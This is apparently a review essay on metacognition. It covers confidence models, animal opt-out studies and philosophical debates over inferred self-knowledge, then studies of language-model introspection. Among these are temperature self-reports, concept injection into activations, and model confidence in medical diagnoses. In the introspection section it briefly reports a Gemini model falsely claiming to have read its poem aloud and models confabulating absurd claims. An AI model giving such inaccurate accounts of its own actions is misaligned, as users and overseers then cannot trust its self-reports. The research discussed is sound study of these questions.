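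In 2019 Carruthers and Williams held that someone curious about her neighbors needs only the question "who are they?" In the first example, they now concede that her curiosity also involves representing the answer as unknown. When the contestant's search fails, she may likewise represent the capital of Australia as unknown. Since the host knows the capital, this representation concerns the contestant's own relation to the answer and not simply a fact about Australia, even if she has no concept of herself or of knowledge.

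But with the signal "unknown" alone, she could only keep searching or pass. She would need a model of her mind to work out that she once knew the name and forgot it, or that seeing a map would help. The concession also does not obviously extend to her feeling that she does know the name, or to her 70% confidence that she will recognize it.

Carruthers and Williams continue to deny that the usual animal experiments show even a simplified form of model-based metacognition. They argue that human judgments about one's own mind and the behavioral tests used with animals seem to draw on no common mental resources. They also consider two other possible cases of model-free metacognition in animals and reject both.

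### Which disagreements are about words

Proust and Carruthers disagree partly about terminology. In 2011 Carruthers said he was happy for Proust to call the use of such feelings "procedural self-knowledge", so long as this did not imply mindreading or metarepresentation. Proust suggests that Carruthers's "epistemic emotions" may be much the same as her "metacognitive feelings".

Carruthers and Ritchie disagreed with Proust about what the feelings track. In 2012 they suggested that an uncertain animal feels bad about the likely loss of a reward, while Proust thinks the feeling tracks the likelihood of error. The rat experiment supports Proust on this point. Carruthers has since accepted that animals value information for its own sake. Animals will choose to find out a few seconds early whether food is coming, even if this means getting less food.

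Proust's definition of "metarepresentation" rules out feelings because they are not conceptual, whereas Shea's leaves open whether a given feeling qualifies. Someone could accept Proust's whole account of how the feeling of knowing arises and still ask, as Shea does, what that feeling represents.

The answer to that question determines when the feeling is mistaken, so the question is not merely verbal. Suppose the contestant feels sure she knows the capital only because fragments of a wrong name come to mind. The right name is not in her memory, but she picks Canberra from the list by luck. Her feeling was correct if it was a forecast that she would answer correctly, but false if it represented the right name as being in her memory.

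## How to tell an estimate of one's own knowledge from an estimate of the task

People usually succeed when they know the answer and fail when they don't, so the contestant would behave much the same whether she estimated her knowledge or her chances of success. Koriat, Carruthers, Proust and Shea disagree about when an estimate based on cues is about the person making it, and mathematical models of confidence help make this disagreement precise.

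### Confidence from one signal or two

Fleming and Daw (2017), in *Self-Evaluation of Decision-Making*, compare three models of how people become confident in a choice. For example, a person may have to say whether a cloud of dots is moving left or right. The true direction, d, is −1 for left and 1 for right, and her answer, a, takes the same values. The dots produce a noisy signal x in her brain, and she answers "right" if x is above zero. Her confidence is the probability that her answer matches the direction, P(a = d).

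In the first-order model, her confidence uses the same signal as her choice. If x varies around d with standard deviation σ, and both directions are equally common, Bayes' rule gives

P(d = 1 | x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−2x/σ²)).

With σ = 1, she answers "right" with 73% confidence when the signal is 0.5 and with 52% confidence when it is 0.05. Her confidence can never drop below 50%, because any signal that favored "left" would have made her answer "left". So she can be unsure of her answer, but she can never think it is probably wrong.

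People notice their mistakes, often within moments of pressing the wrong key. One explanation is the postdecisional model, in which evidence keeps arriving after the choice. Suppose a person's first signal is 0.2, so she answers "right", and the next is −1. The signals sum to −0.8, and the same formula now gives her answer only a 17% chance of being correct.

The second-order model gives her a separate signal y for judging her choice. It is correlated with x, but she cannot consult x itself. She has to work out what x probably was, using y and the answer she gave:

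P(d | y, a) ∝ P(d | y) × P(a | y, d).

The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to". The first factor is what y indicates about the dots. The second is how likely she was to give her answer if the dots were moving in direction d, averaged over all the values x could have had.

Suppose both signals have a standard deviation of 1 and a correlation of 0.5. She answered "right", and y is −1. Based on y alone, there is a 12% chance that the dots were moving right. But given that y, she would have answered "right" 50% of the time if they were moving right and only 12% of the time if they were moving left. Her answer is therefore evidence that they were moving right, and it raises her confidence to 35%. She still suspects a mistake, but less strongly than she would based on y alone. If y is 0, and so favors neither direction, her confidence is about 72%, because she knows that her answers are usually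 correct.

| Model | What confidence uses | Can it fall below 50%? | Does giving an answer affect it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| First-order | The signal behind the choice | No | No |
| Postdecisional | That signal and later evidence | Yes | No |
| Second-order | A separate signal and the answer | Yes | Yes |

The last column allows a test. If people use their own answers as evidence, their confidence should be more accurate when they rate it after answering. Siedlecka and colleagues found this when they asked people whether a word solved an anagram. *Action information contributes to metacognitive decision-making* reports the same improvement in two experiments. The model also predicts that answering first will lower confidence overall, but this happened in only one of the two experiments.

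### Why "second-order" does not settle the content

Fleming and Daw introduce the second-order model with two people, one who makes the choice and another who rates it. They then apply the same formula to one person who does both. They describe this person as inferring "the state of the decider", which sounds like Carruthers's view that people interpret themselves as they interpret others.

But the formula gives the probability that her answer matched the direction of the dots, and anyone in the room can observe both. Someone betting on a penalty kick also estimates whether an action will succeed, and may do so without thinking about the kicker's mind. Fleming (2024) argues in *Metacognition and Confidence* that confidence in one's own decision does count as metacognition. Following Carruthers and Williams (2022), he reasons that whether such confidence is correct depends partly on a mental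 state, the proposition the person has accepted. This is convincing if she is evaluating her judgment that the dots moved right, but if she is evaluating her key press, her estimate need not concern a mental state. Fleming also warns that opt-out tasks often fail to separate confidence in one's decision from uncertainty about the world.

The intermediate steps don't show which kind of estimate it is either. A brain that worked through the formula would represent possible values of x, which is one of its own internal states. But a brain could instead learn from experience which combinations of y and a tend to bring success. Fleming and Daw leave open how the brain carries out the computation. In some experiments, deactivating frontal regions changed how well animals judged their performance but not the performance itself. Heyes, Bang and colleagues (2020) similarly argue in *Knowing Ourselves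 Together* that these results suggest a second-order computation, but that the animals may have learned it by simple trial and error and may carry it out automatically.

"Second-order" can describe what a judgment is about or how it is computed. *Metacognition*, a 2012 overview, uses the term in the first sense, for judgments about how certain a mental state is. Fleming and Daw's model uses it in the second. A first-order model therefore doesn't imply first-order content. For example, someone whose choice and confidence came from one signal could still use that signal to judge that she had seen the dots poorly.

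Peters and Azimi Asrari start from the content instead. They ask how a brain could represent the uncertainty in its own representations, and propose that it combines two things. One is a rough estimate of how noisy a representation is at the moment. The other is an expectation, learned from experience, of how noisy such representations usually are:

P(uncertainty | estimate) ∝ P(estimate | uncertainty) × P(uncertainty).

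Suppose a woman's view of objects at the edge of her vision is poor 70% of the time, but she expects it to be poor only 30% of the time. The view seems clear to her in 80% of the cases where it is good and 40% of the cases where it is poor. When it seems clear, there is a 54% chance that it is poor, but she will put the chance at 18%. Winter and Peters found that simple errors in such expectations could explain why people's confidence at the edge of vision doesn't match their accuracy.

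An estimate of the noise in one's own perception is higher-order, but it is hard to show that the brain makes one. Van Bergen and colleagues used brain scans to measure uncertainty in people's visual cortex, and found that their answers varied more when it was high. Peters and Azimi Asrari object that this shows only that the uncertainty affects choices. Similarly, people make more mistakes with a blurry photograph, even though the photograph does not represent its own blur.

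### A judge with a variable for knowledge, and a table without one

A simpler model shows what difference a representation of one's own knowledge could make. Suppose the contestant knows the answers to half the questions in a quiz, and let K mean that she knows the answer to the current one. For each question, she notes whether a name comes to mind fast, then picks from four options. The probabilities are:

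- P(fast | K) = 0.8 and P(fast | not K) = 0.3
- P(correct | K) = 0.95 and P(correct | not K) = 0.25

Assume also that speed tells her nothing more about her chances once we know whether K is true. Over 2,000 questions, we would expect these results:

| | Questions | Fast | Fast and correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| She knows the answer | 1,000 | 800 | 760 |
| She doesn't know it | 1,000 | 300 | 75 |
| Total | 2,000 | 1,100 | 835 |

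When a name comes fast, a contestant who reasons about her knowledge starts by calculating P(K) = 800/1,100, or about 0.73. She then calculates her chance of being correct as 0.73 × 0.95 + 0.27 × 0.25, or about 0.76.

A second contestant has only a table of past outcomes. It shows that 835 of 1,100 fast answers were correct, so she also says 76%. Nothing in her table represents K. If both contestants see the same questions and have the same memories, we could not tell them apart from any record of their confidence so far.

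New information can distinguish the two kinds of estimate. Suppose the producers tell both contestants that, before this round, they flashed the names of cities on a screen as a hint. A name will now come fast for 80% of the questions they don't know, up from 30%. Speed no longer distinguishes what the first contestant knows from what she doesn't, so her P(K) returns to 0.5 and her confidence drops to 0.60 at once. The second contestant's table still gives 76%. After another 100 fast answers, 60 of them correct, that figure falls only to 75%.

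A larger table could also give the 60% estimate if it had a separate row for rounds with a hint and she had played enough of them. For any fixed list of tests, someone could build a table that passes them all. But a table has no past outcomes for a change that is new, and it becomes unwieldy as the possible changes multiply. Ten circumstances that may each be present or absent require 1,024 rows, each with enough past outcomes to be useful. So a person who adjusts correctly to many unfamiliar circumstances is probably not relying on a table.

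But she may not be representing her knowledge either. K could instead stand for "this question is easy", if half the questions are easy and a name usually comes fast for easy ones. All the numbers would stay the same, and a contestant who reasoned about easiness would also drop to 60% when she heard about the hint. Her drop shows that she has a hidden variable between the cue and her forecast, but the variable could be first-order.

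To tell whether she is judging her own knowledge or how easy the question is, we could ask her to bet on whether an opponent who also knows half the answers will get it right. If a name coming to mind quickly is a sign that the question is easy for everyone, she should give the opponent a 76% chance as well. If it is a sign only of her own knowledge, and what the two of them know is unrelated, the opponent's chance stays at 60%. Real people's knowledge overlaps, so a good judge would choose a figure between the two. Researchers can test language models the same way by checking whether one model's confidence predicts another's success.

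Another approach is to change what people believe about themselves while the task stays the same. In an experiment that Fleming describes, Marcke and colleagues gave people false feedback on how their scores compared with other participants'. This changed their confidence but not their accuracy or speed. A comparison with others doing the same task is information about the person, so it gives them no reason to change their estimate of the task's difficulty. Still, "I tend to do well at this" might be only an estimate of the person's success rate, which, like a footballer's record with penalties, is a fact about the person but not about their mind.

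### Private cues

Private cues, which researchers look for in animals, are another possible sign. In *Multiple demonstrations of metacognition in nonhumans* (2009), Hampton sorted the possible explanations of animals' successes into four classes and called the first three public and the last private.

| What guides the choice | Example | How to rule it out |
|---|---|---|
| Features of the test | A dolphin avoids tones of a pitch that has rarely brought a reward | Switch to new stimuli |
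| The animal's own behavior | A monkey skips after wavering or responding slowly | Offer the choice before the test appears |
| Competition between responses | An animal with no strong tendency to answer presses "skip" instead | Offer "skip" before or after the test |
| Introspection | A monkey skips because its memory seems weak | Not applicable |

The dolphin had to distinguish a tone of 2,100 Hz from lower ones, and it declined more trials as the lower tones got closer to 2,100 Hz. Hampton argues that any of the four mechanisms could explain this. His own monkeys had to accept or decline a memory test before they saw it, and they overwhelmingly declined when there had been no picture to remember. He tentatively concludes that introspection is the most likely explanation for their choices.

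A more recent experiment also suggests that monkeys can use information less public than their own behavior. *Time-sensitive prefrontal involvement in associating confidence with task performance illustrates metacognitive introspection* (2022) describes monkeys that wagered time on their answers. How long they had taken to answer predicted their wagers only when the experimenters disrupted part of the prefrontal cortex, as though the monkeys then fell back on a cruder cue.

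However, whether a cue is private is a poor guide to what a judgment is about. The contestant with the table uses a private cue, since only she can tell how quickly a name came to her, yet she has no variable for her knowledge. A judgment about one's own knowledge can also rest entirely on public facts. Hampton gives the example of a psychologist whose friend asks whether he could answer a six-year-old's question about psychology. The psychologist is confident because of his training, and the friend could predict his success just as well. The psychologist's thought that he knows enough psychology is still about his own knowledge.

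A private cue can also become public without any change in the judgment. Koriat's students made the letters they remembered public when they said them aloud. If a student's estimate was about her memory before she spoke, it was still about her memory afterward.

Private cues matter more for accuracy, because a judge who has only public cues will miss whatever is unusual about her own knowledge. If her confidence predicts her success better than an observer's would, it carries information about her. A good estimate of her own knowledge must carry such information, but the table's forecasts can carry it too.

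### Setting aside a misleading cue

The first contestant stopped relying on speed when she heard about the hint. Discounting a cue in this way seems a more demanding test than using private information, because she has to understand why the cue has become unreliable.

But people discount cues in ordinary first-order judgments too. A cook who learns that her kitchen scale reads 50 grams too high will subtract 50 grams without thinking about her own mind. Someone who learns that large print makes words look easy to remember might likewise conclude that a word is harder to remember than it looks. A person who discounts a cue must have some idea of what produces it, but that idea need not be about her own memory.

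People are bad at discounting misleading cues when they predict what they will remember. They expect to remember words in large print better, though print size makes little or no difference. Participants relied on print size even after Rhodes and Castel warned them about this. People also underestimate how much extra study helps, as in Koriat's word-pair experiments, and a warning from Kornell and Bjork didn't correct that. Warnings worked in two other studies, which gave each participant detailed, personally tailored information.

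Navarro-Báez, Bröder and Undorf (2026), in *Mending metacognitive illusions in JOLs* (judgments of learning), tested whether feedback would work better. In the first of four experiments, 156 students completed three rounds. In each, they studied 40 new words, half of them in large print, and estimated their chance of recalling each one. They knew they would see half of the words again before the test. After the test, some students saw which words they had recalled, sorted by print size and number of study opportunities. Others also saw their own predictions, or saw average results from earlier participants with an explanation of the common mistakes. The rest got no feedback.

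None of the feedback made students rely more on the useful cue, a second study opportunity, or less on the misleading one, print size. On a scale from 0 to 1, the second study opportunity had an effect of 0.86 on recall but only 0.03 on predictions. Print size had an effect of 0.04 on recall and 0.33 on predictions. In the second experiment, 80 participants received either all the kinds of feedback combined or none, and the feedback did not change how they used print size or a second misleading cue, alternating capitals.

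The third experiment added an explanation of why large words feel easier to remember. By the last round, students who got this feedback gave somewhat higher predictions for words they would study twice, though they still greatly underestimated the benefit. The fourth experiment, with 121 students, did not replicate the improvement.

The students had mostly understood the feedback. In the last two experiments, more than 70% of those who saw their results for each word reported, after every round, that they had recalled more of the words they studied twice. Even the students who reported this correctly did not adjust their predictions for individual words, though these subgroups were small enough that a modest effect could have been missed. Navarro-Báez and colleagues suggest that people learned the correct general belief but failed to apply it to each word. In earlier studies, too, feedback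 or practice improved people's overall predictions but not their predictions for single items.

So a person may reason about her memory in general as the first contestant does, while her feeling about a particular word changes as slowly as the table. The comparison with the table isn't exact. In three of the experiments, the influence of print size shrank with practice, as expected if the judge learns from outcomes, but it shrank about as much without feedback. A table that received the outcome for every word should have improved faster.

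This failure doesn't rule out a higher-order reading. A judgment can be about one's own memory and still be swayed by the wrong cue, just as an illusion about the length of a line is still about the line, even though it persists after people learn about it. Similar feedback does improve judgments about the outside world, which might suggest that predictions of one's own memory are a different kind of judgment. Navarro-Báez and colleagues suggest instead that feelings of ease and other personal cues are hard to override while studying. The results do show that requiring successful discounting would be too strict, since it would disqualify many of the human judgments that researchers regard as standard examples of metacognition.

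### One estimate for many tasks

A contestant who estimates her own knowledge could use that estimate to decide whether to buzz, how much to bet, whether to look something up and what to tell a teammate. If a cue affected only one of these decisions, her response to it would look more like a habit.

Some evidence suggests that people's confidence is this versatile. According to Fleming, people can compare their confidence in a visual judgment with their confidence in an auditory one, which suggests that confidence has a common scale. People whose confidence is accurate in one task also tend to be accurate in others, though these correlations are often weak. Brain studies suggest otherwise. Damage to the frontopolar cortex, at the front of the brain, makes people's confidence less accurate for perception but not for memory. Magnetic stimulation of the precuneus, further back, makes it less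 accurate for memory but not for perception.

A judgment can also carry over to new tasks because the tasks share a cue. The monkeys that bet on their answers in perceptual tests kept betting sensibly in memory tests. But Hampton points out that they had responded more slowly both when they were wrong and when they bet little. Slow responses probably go with errors in both kinds of test, so a monkey that relied on its own speed could have kept betting sensibly without learning anything new.

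Even if a common scale is real, it might measure only the chance of success. Prices let a shopper compare apples with shoes without describing the shopper. Similarly, the contestant could use the 76% figure to buzz, bet and advise a teammate without considering whether she knows the answer.

The better test uses tasks in which the chance of knowing the answer differs from the chance of being correct. Suppose a name comes to her quickly, with no hint this time, and the host then offers only two options, so that a guess succeeds half the time. Her chance of being correct rises to 83%, but the chance that she knows the answer is still 73%. If she uses the 83% to place her bet but the 73% to decide whether to study the topic that night, she is tracking something besides her chance of being correct. If she also gives her opponent a lower chance than herself on the same question, she is probably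 not just tracking how easy the question is.

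## Whether a higher-order judgment must be reached without inference

Suppose the contestant's confidence depends on a variable for her own knowledge. She still has to infer its value from cues, such as how quickly a name came to her. One might object that she then has only the kind of theory about herself that an observer could have, and that a judgment is really about one's own mind only if one is directly aware of what it describes. Carruthers would reject this objection, since he holds that people know all their own thoughts by interpretation. But well-known accounts of consciousness and introspection restrict inference, and one could easily assume that the restriction applies to knowledge judgments too.

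### What the restriction on inference is for

The philosopher David Rosenthal uses higher-order thoughts to explain why some mental states are conscious and others are not. For example, a word that flashes past too quickly can cause a perception that the viewer is unaware of. On his theory, a perception is conscious only if the person also has a thought that she is having it. Raymont (2005), in *From HOTs to Self-Representing States*, quotes Rosenthal as requiring this thought to be "noninferential".

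Rosenthal and Weisberg (2008), in *Higher-order theories of consciousness*, allow the higher-order thought to result from an inference, as long as the person is unaware of the inference and her awareness of the perception seems immediate to her.

Suppose a man who doesn't feel angry sees himself scowling in a mirror and concludes that he must be angry. On Rosenthal's theory, this conclusion doesn't make his anger conscious, because he knows he inferred it. But it is still a higher-order thought, because it is about his anger. Rosenthal would not need a condition to exclude inferred thoughts if they could not be about mental states. The condition picks out the higher-order thoughts that make a state conscious.

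The contestant's feeling of knowing might even meet this condition. Koriat holds that the inference behind the feeling is unconscious, so if she thinks "I know this", the thought will seem immediate to her. If she instead reasons that she must have learned the capitals at school, she will be aware of the inference. Both thoughts could be about her memory. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science describes the awareness in theories like Rosenthal's as "plainly different from metacognition". There is therefore little reason to apply these theories' conditions to knowledge judgments.

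Introspection is a closer match. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Introspection* (2010), nearly all philosophers agree that introspection must produce judgments about one's own mind at about the present moment. Many also require it to be fairly direct, though others reject this. The entry gives the example of someone who sees a car twenty feet away and infers from this that she is having a certain visual experience. She has not introspected by the directness condition, which restricts how she reaches her conclusion, but the conclusion is still about her visual experience.

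The entry also excludes from introspection any process that reveals other people's minds in a similar way, so the process Carruthers describes would not count. He can accept this, because a person who interprets herself as she interprets others still reaches a judgment about herself.

A condition that ruled out all unconscious inference would exclude far too much. Carruthers points out that even philosophers who think people perceive their own minds through an "inner sense" accept that this involves unconscious inference. In ordinary vision, too, the brain unconsciously infers solid shapes from flat patterns of light on the retina, and people see the shapes.

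### Inferring what one believes

Some philosophers and psychologists go further and argue that people learn about their own beliefs and desires mainly by inference. In *How we know our minds* (1993), the psychologist Alison Gopnik argued for this view using studies of children. In these studies, an experimenter tricks a child into a false belief, reveals the truth and asks what the child believed a moment ago. Many three-year-olds get this wrong, and they have similar trouble saying what other people believe. At about four, they can do both. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that Gopnik found the same pattern for desires and pretending.

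Gopnik concludes that children need a theory of how minds work before they can describe even their own. She thinks adults don't notice they are using one because they are experts, much as a chess master simply sees that a move is strong. The evidence is disputed. It also doesn't show that children lack direct access to the beliefs they currently hold, because a child who misreports a belief she has just given up may have misremembered it. Gopnik allows that people have some direct evidence about themselves that others lack.

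The philosopher Quassim Cassam defends a similar view of adults. *Cassam on inferentialism* (Byrne and Paul, 2015) quotes his claim that a person knows she has an attitude because she has good evidence for it and draws a sound inference. His draft chapter *Knowing Your Evidence* describes Katherine, who feels a yearning as she puts away her son's clothes and concludes that she wants another child. Cassam argues that she has to interpret the yearning too, because yearning for a child doesn't feel distinctly different from other yearnings. She recognizes it as a yearning for another child partly because she has recently been wondering whether to have one. If she silently says "I want another one", she needs the same background to know what "one" means.

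This could lead to a regress, since Katherine infers her desire from her feelings, her feelings from something else, and so on. Cassam replies that some of the evidence isn't mental, because people also infer their attitudes from their behavior, which they can observe in other ways. He is also open to the idea that people know simple sensations such as pain without inferring them.

Cassam thinks that someone who consciously infers a conclusion must know her evidence. You can't infer from droppings that a pig is nearby unless you know the droppings are there. But when you see a pig, you rely on your visual experience without having to know that you are having it. If Koriat is right that the contestant uses her cues unconsciously, she is more like someone who sees a pig. She could reach a judgment about her memory without first having any thought about the cues.

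Alex Byrne gives an even simpler example of inferred self-knowledge, in which the evidence is entirely about the world. Byrne builds on the philosopher Gareth Evans's remark that people answer "Do you think there will be a third world war?" by thinking about world affairs, not about themselves. Byrne turned this into a rule, which Brie Gertler quotes in *Self-Knowledge and the Transparency of Belief*: "If p, believe that you believe that p", where p is any statement. From "the capital is Canberra", the contestant infers "I believe that the capital is Canberra."

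When the contestant infers that she believes Canberra is the capital from the premise that it is the capital, her conclusion is true. *Self-Knowledge and Transparency* (Byrne and Boyle, 2011) includes Byrne's explanation that nobody can infer anything from a premise without believing it. The reasoning still looks terrible, because Canberra was the capital long before she had heard of it, so the fact that it is the capital is no evidence that she believes it. The conclusion is true even if the premise is false. A man who trusts a fortune-teller's promise that he will meet a beautiful stranger can correctly conclude that he believes he will. The rule works only for oneself, since inferring that someone else believes p because p is true would often lead to mistakes.

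Byrne's critics mostly question whether the rule gives people knowledge. Barnett (2014), in *Inferential Justification and the Transparency of Belief*, accepts that it reliably produces true conclusions but argues that it cannot justify them. Gertler argues that it does not explain privileged access to one's beliefs. Neither objection is a reason to doubt that "I believe that the capital is Canberra" is about a belief. The rule is therefore a counterexample to the assumption that a judgment can be about a mind only if it is based on something that already represents a mind. The contestant does need the concept of belief to follow the rule, as Carruthers would expect, but she already has that concept and doesn't get it from the premise.

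The rule is less useful for the judgments Koriat studied. Byrne considers a parallel inference from "p" to "I know that p", which can go wrong because people believe things they don't know. More importantly, both inferences start from an answer, so they can't explain Dokic's case, in which someone judges that she knows the name of a capital before any city comes to mind.

### Fernández's objection

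In his 2011 exchange with Carruthers, Jordi Fernández argued that people could not know their own beliefs by inference alone. Suppose a student silently says "university fees should not be raised" and infers that she believes it. Fernández thinks she can know this only if she has reason to think that she usually believes what she says in inner speech. To find that out, she would have had to compare her inner speech with her beliefs on earlier occasions, and so would have needed to know those beliefs without inferring them.

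Carruthers replied that people don't learn what others believe by such a method. When someone speaks, the listener's mindreading and language faculties together attribute a belief to the speaker, and she accepts the result unless something suggests deceit. She then knows what the speaker believes, provided the process is generally reliable, even if she hasn't first checked that it is. Carruthers says the same of a person who interprets her own inner speech.

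His reply is persuasive if a reliable process is enough for knowledge, which philosophers dispute. Fernández's standard would also be hard to meet when we judge other people's beliefs, since nobody has compared a stranger's words with a direct view of what he believes. But even if Fernández is right and the student doesn't know what she believes, she has still made a judgment about it.

A stronger version of the objection would be that nobody could acquire the concept of belief without having been directly aware of a belief. Direct awareness would then affect what people can think about, but only because they would need it to learn the concept. They could still judge by inference that someone has a belief, just as someone who learned what rain is by standing in it can infer from the air pressure that it will rain.

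Fernández also raised a case closer to the contestant's "I do not know this." He knows that he believes neither that the number of stars is even nor that it is odd. Since he has no view, he presumably doesn't say to himself that it is even or that it is odd, so there seems to be nothing to interpret. Carruthers's account of how people answer questions about clowns on Jupiter doesn't help, because there a search of memory produces an answer. But Carruthers could say that a failed search also leaves something to interpret, such as the uneasy feeling that the contestant interprets as being unsure.

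### A language model's report on its own temperature

Researchers who study language models have had a similar dispute about a setting called temperature. A language model writes by repeatedly choosing the next word, or part of a word, at random from a list of candidates with different probabilities. The temperature determines how strongly the choice favors the most likely candidates. To apply a temperature T, the software raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to add up to 100%. For example, if two candidates have probabilities of 80% and 20% at a temperature of 1, these become 94% and 6% at 0.5, and 72% and 28% at 1.5. High temperatures therefore tend to make the text more surprising.

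Whoever runs the model sets its temperature, and the model cannot look it up. In *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?*, Comșa and Shanahan (2025) asked one of Google's Gemini models to write a short sentence about elephants and then judge from the sentence whether its temperature was high or low. At a temperature of 0.5, the model wrote that elephants are the largest land animals and answered "LOW". At 1.5, it wrote about "relentless hordes" stampeding for love, called this whimsical and answered "HIGH".

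Comșa and Shanahan count these answers as a minimal form of introspection. On their definition, a model introspects when it accurately describes an internal state and that state helps cause the description. Here the temperature affected the sentence, and the model inferred the temperature from the sentence. They contrast this with a case in which a Gemini model wrote a poem about elephants and then claimed to have read its lines aloud several times. It had not, and was probably imitating what human poets say about their work. Comșa and Shanahan present the temperature answers as examples and acknowledge that the model was sometimes wrong.

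Song, Lederman and colleagues (2025), in *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, object that this definition includes too much. If a nurse takes a sleeping patient's temperature and shows him the thermometer when he wakes, the patient can correctly report a fever without introspecting. They propose that a model introspects only if it learns about its internal states more reliably than an outsider could with equal or less computation. A model that reads its own sentence fails this test because anyone else could read it.

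The first study tested four models from OpenAI and Google at temperatures from 0 to 2. The models were prompted to write a "factual" sentence, a "crazy" sentence or just a sentence about elephants, unicorns or murlocs (creatures from the game *World of Warcraft*). Whatever the actual temperature, they nearly always reported their temperature as "HIGH" after a crazy sentence and "LOW" after a factual one. In a second study, models judged the temperature used to generate sentences that they or other models had written. They did no better than chance, and no better on their own sentences than on others'.

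The results count against Comșa and Shanahan's example even by their own definition, which requires an accurate report. But the two sides need not disagree about what such reports describe:

| What the model reports | Introspection for Comșa and Shanahan? | Introspection for Song and colleagues? | About the model itself? |
|---|---|---|---|
| It read its poem aloud | No | No | Yes |
| Its temperature, correctly inferred from its own text | Yes | No | Yes |
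| Its temperature, inferred from internal activity that an outsider could read only at greater cost | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Song and colleagues say that models incorrectly reported high temperatures, which implies that the reports were about the models' own temperatures. They also accept inference, since they say a model would be introspecting if it inferred its temperature from internal activity that outsiders could examine only with a lot of computation. They require privileged access because, without it, a model's reports would give users no information that an external evaluator couldn't.

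The temperature reports may not be higher-order, because temperature is hardly a mental state. It is a setting applied to the model's output, and Comșa and Shanahan deliberately speak of "internal" states instead of mental ones. The patient who reports a fever is describing himself but not his mind, and a model's report of its temperature may be similar.

"HIGH" may also be only the model's label for a whimsical sentence. A model that reasoned about its temperature should have taken into account that the prompt asked for something crazy. The models didn't, which suggests that they were rating the sentence. This isn't proof, because people also fail to discount print size when they judge their own memories.

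Comșa and Shanahan suggest that a model could judge its uncertainty in a similar way, by answering the same question several times and being less sure if the answers disagreed. An outsider could do this just as easily, so Song and colleagues would not call it introspection. But both the model and the outsider would be estimating how consistent the model's answers are, which is different from how hard the question is.

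### Detecting an injected concept

In another experiment, models seem to detect one fact about themselves and guess another. As a model processes text, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers, called activations. Researchers can find the pattern of activations for a concept such as bread by comparing activations on prompts about bread with those on neutral prompts. They can then "inject" the concept by adding the pattern to the model's activations while it works on something else.

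Jack Lindsey of Anthropic showed in 2025 that models can sometimes notice when a thought has been injected into them. Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, repeated the experiment with 821 concepts and two large open models, Qwen and Llama. They told each model that they would inject a thought about a word on half of the trials, then asked whether it detected a thought and what the thought was about. Qwen reported an injection in 4% to 54% of its coherent responses, depending on the layer, but named the right concept in only 1% to 14%. Llama reported an injection in 4% to 32% and named the right concept in 1% to 13%. Neither model reported an injection in the 80 trials without one.

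Of the 4,733 times Qwen named a wrong concept, 3,542 (74.8%) were "apple". Llama's most common wrong answer was also "apple", at 21.3%. If the models had partly recognized the injected concept, one would expect their wrong answers to resemble it. Lederman and Mahowald conclude that the models detect that something unusual has happened without detecting what it is. On their account, the models name the right concept only because the injection also makes them more likely to talk about it.

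Further experiments supported this separation:

- When the injected word already appeared in the conversation, the models named it more often, but their detection rates rose less.
- When the researchers stopped the injection before Qwen began its answer, it detected injections about as often. At later layers, however, it mentioned the right concept much less.
- Qwen's wrong guesses came about 12 words into its answers, while correct ones took about 15 to 43 words, depending on the layer.

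The models could be reporting detection only because injection makes them more likely to say "yes". Injection had little effect on their answers to ordinary questions whose answer is no, such as whether Australia is larger than Asia. But when Lederman and Mahowald showed the models a transcript and asked whether another model had received an injection, at many layers the models said yes as often as they did about themselves. They had no evidence about the other model, so their reports about themselves at those layers are not convincing either.

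Lederman and Mahowald therefore concentrated on layers where the models said yes more often about themselves. Even there, injections led Qwen to make some absurd claims. In one setup, it said in 29% of trials that it could feel its hands, and in 16% that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. But at these layers Qwen reported injected thoughts more often than it agreed to any of the absurd claims, so a tendency to agree with strange suggestions probably doesn't explain all of its reports.

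Such a tendency would be a bigger problem for a higher-order reading than inference is. If an injection merely pushed the model toward "yes", it would have caused an accurate answer, which seems to be enough for Comșa and Shanahan's definition. But that answer would be no more about the model's activations than the model's claim about its hands is. A model that inferred the injection from some sign of disturbance in its own processing would more plausibly be making a judgment about itself.

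Lederman and Mahowald are unsure whether the models detect injections directly. In an earlier version of their paper, they argued that the models do, because at some layers Qwen reported far more injections in itself than in another model. They later noticed that the prompt about the other model was much longer. When they asked Qwen about itself in an equally long prompt, it reported few injections at those layers too. When they used a short prompt about another model, Qwen reported far more injections than before, though often still fewer than it reported in itself. This leaves some evidence for direct access, but Lederman and Mahowald no longer put much weight on it. They still regard the detection as introspection.

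## Whether language models' confidence tracks their own ability or question difficulty

Many users ask language models how sure they are of an answer. If a model's confidence predicts whether its answer is right, the model may be assessing its own knowledge, or it may only be estimating how hard the question is. Several groups have tried to distinguish these explanations by comparing models with each other, because an estimate of difficulty should predict other models' success about as well as the model's own.

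### Accurate confidence from a judge of difficulty

Suppose two models each answer the same 100 questions, half easy and half hard. Beforehand, each predicts that it will get every easy question right and every hard one wrong. Each then gets 45 easy questions and 10 hard ones right, though not always the same ones as the other model, so 85 of its 100 predictions are correct. But the two models made identical predictions, so each model's predictions are just as accurate about the other model as about itself.

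Nazzal draws a stronger conclusion from accurate confidence in *Large Language Models Show Metacognitive Sensitivity in Medical Reasoning* (2026). Nazzal generated 45 descriptions of invented patients whose symptoms pointed, with varying clarity, to Alzheimer-type decline or to cognitive problems caused by depression. Some descriptions included conflicting signs or left out useful information. GPT-4.1 nano, a small OpenAI model, was given each description with three different prompts, and each time it chose a diagnosis and stated its confidence. In the 108 trials where the evidence favored one diagnosis, the model was right 93.5% of the time.

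The model's confidence separated right answers from wrong ones well. If we pick one right and one wrong answer at random, there is an 88% chance that the model was more confident in the right one, compared with 50% if it were guessing. The model was also about five points more confident when it was right, after Nazzal adjusted for the strength of the evidence. Nazzal calls this "second-order sensitivity" and argues that confidence was not merely a by-product of how much evidence there was. The phrase here means that confidence goes with correctness, and does not describe what a judgment is about or how the model computes it.

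Someone judging only the difficulty of each case could have done nearly as well. All seven errors came from two of the twelve kinds of case, both with moderate evidence for Alzheimer's and either conflicting or missing information. A judge who knew only the kind of case and always gave the model's average confidence for that kind would score 0.86. Adjusting for evidence doesn't rule out that the model's confidence tracks difficulty, because the adjustment relied on weights Nazzal assigned to the symptoms, and a case can be hard for other reasons. Nazzal gave the same cases to four other OpenAI models but did not check whether one model's confidence predicted another's errors. Nazzal doesn't claim that the model thinks about its own thinking.

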